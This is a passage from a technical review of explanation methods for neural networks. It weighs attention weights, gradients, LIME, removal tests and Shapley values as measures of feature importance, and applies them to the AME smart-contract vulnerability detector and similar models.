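$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

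Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. Here are some of the averages:

| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, predicted negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, predicted to be about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
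| Hospital notes, predicted to show no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across the tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simple encoder that processes each word by itself.

Jain and Wallace suspect the BiLSTM is the cause, because it mixes information between words. By the time attention weights the vector for "waste", that vector may also contain information about the rest of the review. A user still sees the weight displayed over "waste" alone.

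AME falls between the two designs. It encodes each expert pattern separately, as the simple encoder does with words, but its graph feature mixes information from the whole function. Separate encoding does not necessarily make the pattern weights better explanations, because AME's weights lack the direct effect on the output that the simple encoder's weights have by multiplying the vectors.

Neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth for what a network's prediction depends on, and Jain and Wallace don't present them as such. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But noise would also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's τ with either of them.

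### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace also expected very different weights to change the prediction. To test this, they kept a trained network's word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times for each text. In many cases the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

They then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste" and scored the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. With nearly all the attention on "was" instead, the score was still 0.01. A user who saw the second set of weights would get a different explanation for the same prediction.

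A network can behave this way if its word vectors all carry the same verdict. In a simple attention network, as shown earlier, the score is the sum of all $\alpha_t c_t$ (each word's attention weight times the final layer's number for it). If a BiLSTM has spread the negative verdict over the whole review, so that every $c_t$ is −4.6, then

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,c_t = -4.6 \sum_t \alpha_t = -4.6$$

for any weights that sum to 1. The sigmoid of −4.6 is 0.01, whichever word gets the attention.

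There were exceptions, such as when the network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes are strong evidence of diabetes, and the prediction no longer holds when the network stops attending to them. So attention weights can matter a lot for one prediction and very little for the opposite prediction by the same network.

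### The reply: weights belong to a trained network

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and left the other parameters unchanged. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. It is unsurprising that other weights can give the same output, but this doesn't show that any trained network would produce them.

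Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. In their view, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". For example, a review can contain several words that would each justify a negative verdict, and a network that attends to one of them isn't wrong just because it could have attended to another.

They proposed several tests of their own, the first of which checked whether a network needs attention at all. They trained networks with all attention weights fixed at the same value and compared them with ordinary ones. On the diabetes task, the F1 score fell from 77.5% to 70.6%. On a task that separates business news from world news, it fell only from 96.4% to 96.0%. They dropped the two news tasks from the rest of their study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

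Their next test trained a complete adversary. This is a second network that learns to match the first network's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{difference in prediction} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in attention}$$

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. Such networks do exist. On film reviews, one of them had an F1 score of 90.6%, compared with 90.2% for the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. But the search for separate weights for each text had exaggerated how easily attention can change without affecting predictions.

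Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the original weights contain useful information that the adversarial ones lack. They trained a simple model that processes each word by itself and had to use a given set of weights. These were its F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 40.4% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 86.3% |
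| Learned by the simple model itself | 69.9% | 92.0% | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| From the original network | 75.3% | 93.1% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| From an adversary | 50.3% | 93.2% | 59.2% | 70.0% |

The original network's weights worked better than those the simple model learned, so they contain information about which words matter. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights worked much worse than equal weights. The adversary's own F1 score on the long reviews was 90.5%, so a network can predict well with weights that are poor guides to the important words.

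The last test has a weakness, though. The original network reads the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the weights could contain information about the label. If a network attended to the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, a simple model might learn to predict the label from that pattern, even if the words themselves were uninformative.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that trained networks with different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and they caution against treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend it as a possible source of plausible explanations, which people would have to evaluate. That defense doesn't help AME much, because Liu and colleagues present its weights as the reasons behind a prediction, which is a claim about faithfulness.

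*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested attention by setting weights to zero in trained text classifiers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that the size of a weight helped to predict how much the output would change, but gradients predicted it better. The formula for the simple network shows one possible reason. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5 and a $c_t$ of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a $c_t$ of 3. If the other weights are not rescaled, setting the first word's weight to zero changes the score by 0.05, and setting the second's to zero changes it by 0.6. The gradient of the score with respect to a weight is $c_t$, which the weight alone does not include.

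### What these tests can show about AME

Shuffling AME's weights can never change its label, because they are read-out weights.

This result does not count as a failed test, because shuffling cannot distinguish accurate feature scores from inaccurate ones if the model doesn't use them to make its prediction. Even if AME measured each feature's contribution perfectly and printed the results next to the label, shuffling those numbers wouldn't change the label. The same is true of SHAP and LIME scores, which no model uses to make its predictions.

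The other tests differ in how much they could reveal about AME:

| Test | What it could show for AME |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the weights, zeroing them, or searching for adversarial ones | Nothing new, because the label never changes |
| Setting all weights to 0.25 | Nothing new, because the accuracy never changes |
| Comparing the weights with gradients or leave-one-out scores | Whether they rank the features as other measures do |
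| Training an adversary | Whether an equally accurate AME can have very different weights |
| Giving the weights to a simple model | Whether they contain useful information, if they don't reveal the label |

The warning about revealing the label is especially relevant to AME, which computes its weights from the final vector *v*. That vector also determines the label, so the weights could differ between vulnerable and safe functions for that reason alone.

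Wiegreffe and Pinter's main defence of attention also doesn't apply to AME. They argue that attention weights deserve some trust because the network learned to use them. The formula for AME's read-out weights has no parameters of its own, and AME makes the same predictions without it. By their standard, attention weights are a poor explanation of a detector that doesn't need them.

The most direct remaining test is to compare the weights with other measures. A single function would not be enough, because four features have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match another one perfectly about 4% of the time. An average τ over 1,000 functions would be much more informative. Liu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

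### Planting a feature that must matter

Because measures of importance disagree, it is unclear which one to believe. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the data so that they knew which words a network had to use.

They took 12,000 beer reviews and gave each a random label, so that nothing in the original text could help predict it. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in those with a negative label. A network that ignored the articles would be right about half the time.

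The network, a BiLSTM with attention, was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention. They made up 7.9% of the words, so uniform weights would have given them almost as much.

The articles therefore got 1.09 times the uniform weight, although the network's accuracy depended entirely on them. For comparison, the largest weight for `withdraw` is 1.08 times the uniform weight. A feature whose weight is close to uniform can still decide the label.

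The BiLSTM may again be part of the explanation. In "the beer", the vector for "beer" can encode that the previous word was "the", so the network can learn the label from that vector without attending to the article. Attention could then accurately show which vectors the network used but still mislead a reader about which words it used. Zhou and colleagues did find that some articles stood out from their immediate neighbours, but larger differences elsewhere in the text hid this.

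In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, all articles were the same randomly chosen word. One network attended almost exclusively to the informative articles. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the training ten more times, this pattern did not persist, and the networks sometimes gave the uninformative articles more than their share of the attention. All of these networks were more than 97% accurate, so even when accuracy is high, convincing weights from one training run are weak evidence about the weights from another.

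Rationale models did better in the first experiment. These models select some words and pass only those to a classifier, so omitted words cannot influence the label. Zhou and colleagues trained them to select a set share of the words, from 7% to 15%. With one exception, the selections were close to the best possible for that share: they consisted almost entirely of articles when the share was small, and included almost all the articles when it was large. But in the second experiment, the models also selected some of the uninformative articles. Blocking the omitted words therefore doesn't guarantee that every selected word mattered to the classifier.

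Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run of this kind before anyone relies on an explanation method. For AME, it could work as follows:

1. Replace the label of every function in the data with the result of a coin toss.
2. Set the "yes" or "no" digit of one pattern, such as `balanceDeduction`, to match the new label. Leave the graph and the other patterns unchanged.
3. Train AME on the altered data. If it is almost always right on new functions, it must be using that digit.
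4. Check whether the weight of `balanceDeduction` is clearly higher than the other three.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the other patterns, and with several random seeds.

Changing the digit directly matters because otherwise the graph would contain the same information, and AME could learn the label from the graph. If the planted pattern's weight stayed near 0.25, the weights would have failed in a case where the right answer was known. A high weight on the altered data would be encouraging, but real functions contain weaker and overlapping signals, so the weights could still fail on real functions.

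### What attention leaves out

The experiments show that attention can miss important features. Lopardo and colleagues' analysis of a small text classifier with a single layer of attention shows why. They derived formulas for two other explanations of its predictions, the gradient and LIME, and compared them with attention.

With a single set of attention weights, and with the score again equal to the sum of all $\alpha_t c_t$, the gradient for word *t* is

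$$\nabla_t = \alpha_t\left(u + \frac{c_t - \text{score}}{\sqrt{d}}\,k\right)$$

*d* is the length of the key vectors. Changing the word's vector in the direction *u* raises $c_t$ fastest, and changing it in the direction *k* attracts more attention to the word. The first term is the effect of changing what the word contributes. The second is the effect of giving the word more attention, which raises the score if $c_t$ is above the current score and lowers it if $c_t$ is below.

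The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, which helps to explain why attention and gradients can agree fairly well in simple networks, such as those with the simple encoder in Jain and Wallace's experiments. But the rest of the expression contains the word's content and the final layer, which are not part of the attention weight.

LIME removes random words from the text, puts a placeholder in their place, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the score. For a long text in which each word occurs once, Lopardo and colleagues found that the LIME score of word *t* is approximately

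$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,c_t - \alpha'_t\,c'_t\right)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $c'_t$ are the values for a placeholder in the same position. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute.

For example, suppose one word in a long review has an attention weight of 0.05 and a $c_t$ of −4, while another has a weight of 0.08 and a $c_t$ of 0.5. If placeholders contribute nothing, the LIME scores are about −0.30 and 0.06. The second word has the higher attention weight, but the first has five times as much effect, in the opposite direction.

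Attention weights therefore leave out what the item's vector contains, what the final layer does with it, and whether the result raises or lowers the score. LIME includes all of these, as well as a comparison with a replacement. AME's inner products include the content of each feature's vector, but they leave out the layers after *v* and any comparison with a reference.

The formulas, whether exact or approximate, hold only for this single-layer model. Real language models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could grow from layer to layer. Their model also has no step like the BiLSTM, which mixes words before attention, so attention has an easier task than in many real networks.

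Some researchers object to using gradients or LIME to judge attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Neely and colleagues that agreement between explanation methods is no evidence of quality unless the right answer is known, since two methods can share a mistake. This objection weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation test, but not the evidence from the planted articles, where the right answer was known, or from the formulas, which show directly what a weight omits.

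### BioSync: four features with weights near 0.25

The closest parallel to AME comes from health sensing. *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) presents a small network that combines measurements of heart rhythm, brain activity, movement and speech. Like AME, the network turns each group of measurements into a vector and reports four softmax weights that sum to 1, so the uniform weight is again 0.25.

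BioSync has two branches. The first uses attention to weight and combine the four vectors, then passes the result through further layers to produce a score. The second is a linear model that computes a score from all 22 original measurements. BioSync adds the two scores and applies a sigmoid. Its attention weights therefore affect the prediction, unlike AME's, but the measurements can also affect it through the linear branch, which doesn't use those weights.

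Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues tested BioSync on simulated people whose cognitive decline varied in severity. They created seven kinds of population in which each measurement carried either some direct information about the outcome or none, and generated eight datasets of 360 people for each kind. In an eighth kind, the outcome depended on a combination of measurements.

To measure how much a group contributed, they replaced its values with the average from the training data and recorded the fall in AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. The table shows the results for four of the populations. Each cell gives a group's mean attention weight, then the fall in AUC after its removal. The last column is the average rank correlation between the two:

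| Simulated population | Heart | Brain | Movement | Speech | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person shows the decline in only some groups | 0.249 / 0.041 | 0.250 / 0.023 | 0.250 / 0.039 | 0.251 / 0.023 | −0.32 |
| Speech carries no information | 0.250 / 0.037 | 0.250 / 0.026 | 0.250 / 0.027 | 0.250 / −0.002 | +0.17 |
| Noise is structured and differs between groups | 0.250 / 0.034 | 0.250 / 0.010 | 0.250 / 0.001 | 0.250 / 0.015 | +0.15 |
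| Outcome depends on heart and brain together (1,440 people) | 0.255 / 0.069 | 0.254 / 0.068 | 0.245 / 0.045 | 0.246 / 0.028 | +0.70 |

In the seven populations with direct signals, every mean attention weight was between 0.249 and 0.251. The effect of removing a group ranged from a fall in AUC of 0.041 to a rise of 0.002. The rank correlation between the weights and these effects ranged from −0.32 to +0.32 and averaged +0.07, so the weights barely indicated which groups mattered most.

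The population with uninformative speech is the clearest case, because speech is known not to matter there. Removing speech made practically no difference, as it should, but attention gave speech the same mean weight as the other three groups.

In the first row, only speech's weight is above 0.25 after rounding, of the four mean weights, so speech would be the only high feature under AME's threshold. But removing heart rhythm lowered AUC by 0.041, nearly twice as much as removing speech.

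The weights varied somewhat from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.018 in the simplest population. If the variation was roughly normal, about two thirds of the weights were between 0.23 and 0.27, which is also the range of the four weights for `withdraw`. A spread of that size can therefore occur in a network whose weights don't track what the features contribute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also tested whether the near-uniform weights were an artefact of training. Longer training, a different optimiser or a higher attention temperature (which here made the weights vary more) raised their standard deviation to as much as 0.158. None of these changes improved the AUC, and some lowered it from 0.874 to as little as 0.769, so weights that look more informative to a reader did not come with better predictions in this network.

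The linear branch explains much of the result. In the seven populations with direct signals, the attention branch accounted for only 11–29% of the variance in the combined score, and the linear branch alone had almost the same AUC as the full model. If a feature affects the score mostly through the linear branch, there is little reason to expect its attention weight to reflect that effect.

The last row of the table fits this explanation. In that row, the outcome is positive when hidden heart and brain values are both high or both low, so neither value helps much alone and a linear model cannot use the combination. The attention branch accounted for 46% of the variance, and the rank correlation rose to +0.70. With 360 people instead of 1,440, the correlation was +0.40. Attention weights may be more informative when the prediction depends on the branch that contains them. But the differences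 between the weights were still tiny, and both results come from the same kind of simulated population.

By this reasoning, AME's weights are less likely than BioSync's to track what the prediction depends on, because none of AME's prediction passes through its weights, while some of BioSync's does. But AME's weights, unlike BioSync's, compare each feature with the final vector, so they could reflect importance in another way. BioSync makes it more plausible that AME's features contribute unequally despite their nearly equal weights, but does not prove it.

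The evidence is also limited because all of these populations were synthetic, with effects that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues chose themselves, and because heart rhythms differ greatly from source code. Removal was an imprecise measure at this sample size. In the populations where the true strength of the signals was known, its rank correlation with that strength averaged only +0.37. Some of the disagreement between attention and removal could therefore come from noise in the removal measurements, but that noise would not explain why the uninformative speech group kept a weight of 0.250.

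An attention weight also does not necessarily show how reliable a sensor is. In a separate experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues added bursts of interference to the simulated recordings. The amount of interference in a signal was almost uncorrelated with the weight the signal received, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.06. In a variant with a separate indicator of signal quality, the rank correlation between the gates and reliability was 0.78. If developers want a weight to measure a specific quantity, it helps to give the network information about that quantity.

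### Learning to read attention

Attention weights can still contain useful information despite these failures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, a method that learns to use a language model's attention weights to predict what would happen if part of its input were removed.

Some of a language model's attention heads are much more informative than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals (27, 21 and 25 yards). One head attended strongly to these three numbers in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

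AT2 gives each head a coefficient instead of treating them all alike. The score for a part *i* of the input, such as a word or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\,A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head *h* pays to that part and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. Suppose there are two heads. The first gives part A a weight of 0.6 and part B a weight of 0.1, and the second does the reverse. A plain average gives both parts 0.35. If the coefficients are 2 and 0, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, because AT2 has learned to ignore the second head.

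To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues carried out the following steps:

1. Take 2,000 example inputs and the model's response to each.
2. For each example, remove a random half of the input on average, and measure how likely the model still is to give the same response. Do this 32 times.
3. For each removal, add up the scores of the parts that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, after a logit transformation that stretches the range from 0 to 1 over all real numbers.

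AT2 needs about 64,000 runs of the language model once, up front. It can then score a new input from attention weights the model has already computed. Even if AT2 has to recompute them, scoring takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring parts and measuring how much less likely the original response became. They also tested how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as a method that needs many removals for every new example. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

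Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the models' answers in a question-answering task where most of the supplied passages were irrelevant.

AT2 supports a narrower claim than Ozdag and Liu and colleagues make. The weights became a good guide only after Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the effects of removing parts of the input and fitted the coefficients to those effects. A user who looked at the raw weights of one head, or at the average across heads, could not have known whether to trust them. AT2 also adds up the scores of separate parts, so it can miss cases where two parts matter only together, as a transfer and a late balance deduction do in reentrancy.

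AME's developers could do a similar calibration by fitting a coefficient to each feature's inner product with *v*, so that the result predicts how the score changes without that feature. This would remove one problem with the published weights, their dependence on the length of an encoder's output, because doubling that length would halve the fitted coefficient. If the best prediction came from coefficients near zero, the inner products would contain little information about the effects of removal.

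But AT2 is worthwhile mainly because a long text has thousands of parts and each run of a language model takes a lot of computation. AME is a small network with only four features, so its developers could run all 16 combinations of present and absent features for every function and measure the effects directly.

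## How can a feature's real contribution be measured?

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and see what changes. A removal test takes the feature out of a trained detector's input and records the change in the detector's score or accuracy. A retraining test trains a new detector without the feature and compares it with the original. A Shapley value is the feature's average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. These methods can give very different numbers for the same feature.

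### Two redundant features

Suppose a detector scores a function 0.9 if the function contains one or both of two features, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Feature A could be the `callValueInvocation` pattern, and feature B could be the graph's record of the same fact.

If we remove feature A, the score stays at 0.9 because B is still there. The same happens if we remove B and keep A. Removing both lowers the score by 0.8, so removing one feature at a time does not show that they matter.

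To calculate the Shapley values, we start with neither feature and add them one at a time, in both orders. The first feature added, whether A or B, raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second adds nothing. Each feature's average is therefore 0.4, and the two values add up to the full difference of 0.8.

A retraining test would show no drop in performance for either feature, because a new detector can learn from B whatever the old one learned from A. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives an example in which the two features with the strongest signal were correlated. Refitting the model without one of them reduced performance only slightly because the other compensated, so both scored lower than a less important feature that was uncorrelated with them.

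The table adds two other detectors. One uses only A, although B contains the same information. The other gives 0.9 only if both features are present, as in reentrancy, where a transfer and a late deduction are dangerous only together.

| Detector | Drop without A | Drop without B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Retraining without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no loss |
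| Uses only A, though B is a copy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | no loss |
| Needs both, which are different facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | loss |

The Shapley values are the same whether the detector needs both features or can use either one. The removal test distinguishes these cases, but the drops it measures are not shares of the score. When the detector needs both features, the two drops add up to 1.6, twice the full difference.

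Retraining without A shows no loss for the detector that uses only A, even though that detector depends on A completely. Retraining measures whether the rest of the data can make up for the missing feature, not whether an existing detector uses it. It is the right test for a researcher deciding whether a pattern is worth extracting, but a developer who wants to know why AME flagged `withdraw` needs removal tests or Shapley values.

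### AME has only 16 subsets

For any number of features *n*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set *S* of features other than *i*. Here, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the detector's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order.

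With four features, the three besides the one being measured can form eight sets. In that feature's Shapley value, the empty set and the full set of three each have a weight of 1/4, and the other six sets have 1/12 each. A removal test uses only the full set, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the test as a Shapley estimate based on a single subset.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this formula is the only one with four properties:

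- The values add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- Two features that have the same effect in every subset get the same value.
- A feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- If the output is the sum of two parts, each feature's value is the sum of its values for the parts.

AME's read-out weights lack the third property, because softmax gives every feature a positive weight.

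The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, which have about a million subsets. AME has four features and therefore 16 subsets. Its developers could compute the graph feature once per function and rerun only the small layers that combine the features for each subset. For 1,000 test functions, this would take 16,000 runs of those layers.

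Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 if the graph feature is present, or if `callValueInvocation` and `balanceDeduction` are both present, and 0.1 otherwise. It ignores `enoughBalance`. For a function with all four features, the results are:

| Feature | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Graph feature | 0 | 0.53 |
| `callValueInvocation` | 0 | 0.13 |
| `balanceDeduction` | 0 | 0.13 |
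| `enoughBalance` | 0 | 0 |

Removing any single feature changes nothing, so four removal tests would suggest that the detector uses none of its features. The Shapley values correctly separate the ignored pattern from the others, but they do not show that the two useful patterns work only as a pair. A developer could see this from the 16 outputs, which are few enough to read in full.

A feature's measured contribution also depends on whether the output being explained is the score or the label. AME rounds its score to a label, so a feature that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 does not change the label. That feature would get credit from Shapley values computed on the score before rounding, but not from those computed on the label.

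### What stands in for a missing feature

AME expects four inputs and cannot run on three, so something has to take the missing feature's place.

The simplest replacement for a pattern's yes/no digit is 0, but a 0 means that the function lacks the pattern, not that its presence is unknown. For `callValueInvocation`, a 0 is strong evidence that the function is safe.

This replacement also assigns a contribution of 0 to any pattern that is already absent. If a function lacks a balance check, replacing "no" with "no" changes nothing, so `enoughBalance` gets a 0 even if the detector flagged the function because the check was missing.

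Another option is to replace the pattern's vector with zeros. But a trained AME may never have received such a vector, in which case its output would be an extrapolation.

For most purposes, it is better to average the score over the possible answers. Suppose a function scores 0.9 with `balanceDeduction` set to "yes" and 0.3 with "no", and 40% of functions have the pattern. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Removing the pattern lowers the score by 0.36, whereas replacing "yes" with "no" lowers it by 0.60.

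The graph feature has no short list of possible values, but developers could use its values from other functions. With 100 reference functions, they would need at most 1,600 runs of the small layers to cover the 16 subsets for each function they explain, which is still manageable.

### The trouble with correlated features

Replacing some of a function's features with those of another function can produce combinations no real function could have. If the graph comes from one function and the patterns from another, the graph may contain a `call.value` command while `callValueInvocation` is "no", or `timestampContamination` may be "yes" for a function that never reads the time.

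A detector's output for an impossible function may reveal little about how it handles real ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Hooker and colleagues, who showed that a drop after a feature is removed can come entirely from the detector's failure on unrealistic inputs. It also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. They showed that a model can be built to discriminate against people in real data but get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP, because it behaves differently on the artificial inputs these tools create.

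To avoid impossible functions, developers could borrow missing features only from functions that match on the features still present. But this can credit a feature that the detector ignores. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 if A is present and 0.1 otherwise, and never uses B. A and B always occur together, in half of all functions. For a function with both, the average outputs are:

| Features kept | Borrowing from any function | Borrowing from matching functions |
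|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.4** | **0.2** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0** | **0.2** |

B gets half the credit when values are borrowed only from matching functions, because A's presence can be inferred from B. If values can be borrowed from any function, B gets no credit, which is the right result if the aim is to find out what the detector uses.

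According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues recommend unrestricted borrowing for almost all purposes, whereas Aas and colleagues prefer matching for risk management because it avoids implausible inputs. Unrestricted borrowing seems better for testing whether AME's weights are faithful, since an ignored feature should get no credit. The developers would still have to check how much of the result comes from impossible combinations.

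Correlation can also distort some importance measures. According to *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), a feature containing only noise can score higher than every useful feature if it correlates strongly with several useful features that correlate only modestly with one another. AME's graph feature is not noise, but it overlaps with all three patterns, so a high importance score could partly reflect information that the detector takes from the patterns. Training a detector without the graph is a useful check, because removing a noise feature should not reduce performance.

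### AME without its patterns or its graph

Liu and colleagues ran retraining tests of this kind, training one version of AME on the patterns alone and another on the graph alone. Both were less accurate than the full detector on all three flaws, and leaving out the graph reduced accuracy more than leaving out the patterns.

They plot these results without giving figures, but describe the graph-only version as almost identical to TMP, an earlier detector based on graphs. TMP's accuracy therefore gives a rough idea of what AME achieves without its patterns:

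| Flaw | TMP | AME | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 84.48% | 90.19% | 5.71 |
| Timestamp dependence | 83.45% | 86.52% | 3.07 |
| Infinite loop | 74.61% | 80.32% | 5.71 |

The comparison isn't exact. AME's graphs keep important variables as core nodes, while TMP's keep only important calls, so some of the improvement may come from better graphs. The two detectors may also have been tested on different functions. The earlier calculation from accuracy, precision and recall put the vulnerable share of AME's reentrancy test at about 40%, but TMP's figures imply about 34%. This difference probably has little effect on accuracy. If TMP's error rates stayed the same, its accuracy with a 40% share would be 84.3%.

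The patterns may have prevented both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. On reentrancy, AME missed 10.3% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 17.4% for TMP. It wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the safe ones, compared with 14.6% for TMP.

In the retraining tests, which don't use the weights, the graph feature is also the most important of the four. However, the three patterns have a combined weight of 0.73 for `withdraw`, which would suggest that together they matter more than the graph, while the retraining tests suggest that they matter less.

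A detector trained only on patterns also gets very little information, because the patterns probably give at most four combinations of answers in the reentrancy test.

Adding the patterns to a detector that already has the graph raises accuracy by 5.71 points, but this understates what the patterns can do because the graph repeats much of their information. If the patterns-only version reached 80% accuracy on reentrancy, where labelling every function as safe would be right about 60% of the time, adding the patterns first would gain about 20 points. Their Shapley value, the average of the two gains, would then be 12.9 points, and the graph's would be 17.3. These values come from retrained detectors, so they describe the information in the data and not how the finished AME uses it.

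Liu and colleagues did not test any pattern separately, so their experiments provide no evidence that `callValueInvocation` matters more than `balanceDeduction`, although the weights rank them in that order. Testing each pattern would take three more versions of AME. Testing every combination would take 15 versions, or 75 training runs with five random seeds per version, which is feasible for such a small network.

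Researchers who test a model without several features should delete them from the training data rather than shuffle them. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) found that deleting or shuffling a single feature gave almost the same accuracy, but shuffling several gave lower accuracy than deleting them, because shuffled features stay in the data as noise that the model sometimes uses.

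### VulnLens: removal and retraining compared

VulnLens combines code with seven written descriptions of it. Trad and colleagues ran both a removal test and a retraining test on these descriptions, so the two tests can be compared directly. In the removal test, they trained VulnLens normally but withheld the descriptions at test time. In the retraining test, they trained a separate detector on code alone.

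They also trained a version in which every training function came with another function's descriptions, though the test functions kept their own. The table converts their average percentages into approximate numbers of functions:

| Version | Flaws found, out of 266 | False alarms, out of 260 safe functions | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VulnLens | 219 | 82 | 75.5% | 77.2% |
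| Descriptions withheld at test time | 154 | 39 | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Trained on code alone | 196 | 99 | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Trained with mismatched descriptions | 201 | 135 | 62.0% | 66.8% |

Withholding the descriptions from the trained VulnLens lowered its F1 score by 10.1 points, while a detector trained on code alone scored only 7.3 points lower than the full VulnLens. Trad and colleagues explain that VulnLens had never learned to work without descriptions, so withholding them measures its dependence on them. The detector trained on code alone could adapt, so the 7.3-point difference is a better estimate of what the descriptions add.

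By accuracy, however, the order is reversed. Withholding the descriptions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and training without them lowered it by 7.6. The table shows that without descriptions, VulnLens found 65 fewer flaws but also raised 43 fewer false alarms, so it flagged fewer functions overall. This may explain the reversal, because F1 leaves out correctly cleared functions, and missed flaws therefore lower it more than they lower accuracy here.

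Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from lower scores overall rather than from lost information. If most scores fell by a similar amount, the detector could still rank functions well, and lowering its threshold would recover some of the missed flaws. Comparing AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, would help separate these effects. The same problem would affect a removal test of AME that counted only changed labels.

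A company deciding whether the descriptions are worth paying for should look at the detector trained on code alone. The removal test gives a better idea of what would happen to a detector already in use if the language model that writes the descriptions became unavailable.

Descriptions improved VulnLens's accuracy only when they matched the code. With mismatched descriptions, the detector was less accurate than one trained on code alone, even though it had the same extra layers for reading descriptions as the full detector. The extra layers by themselves therefore can't explain VulnLens's advantage.

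These tests treat all seven descriptions as one feature, so they do not show whether, for example, the description of memory accesses contributes more than the description of control flow.

### Shapley values for combined inputs

Shapley values can divide credit among several inputs. *MERIT* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) calculated them exactly for a decoder with five inputs, only one more than AME has. The decoder identifies which of four simultaneous speakers a person is listening to. Its inputs are the person's brain activity (EEG), eye movements and head movements, the motion in a video of the scene, and the part of the image the person is looking at.

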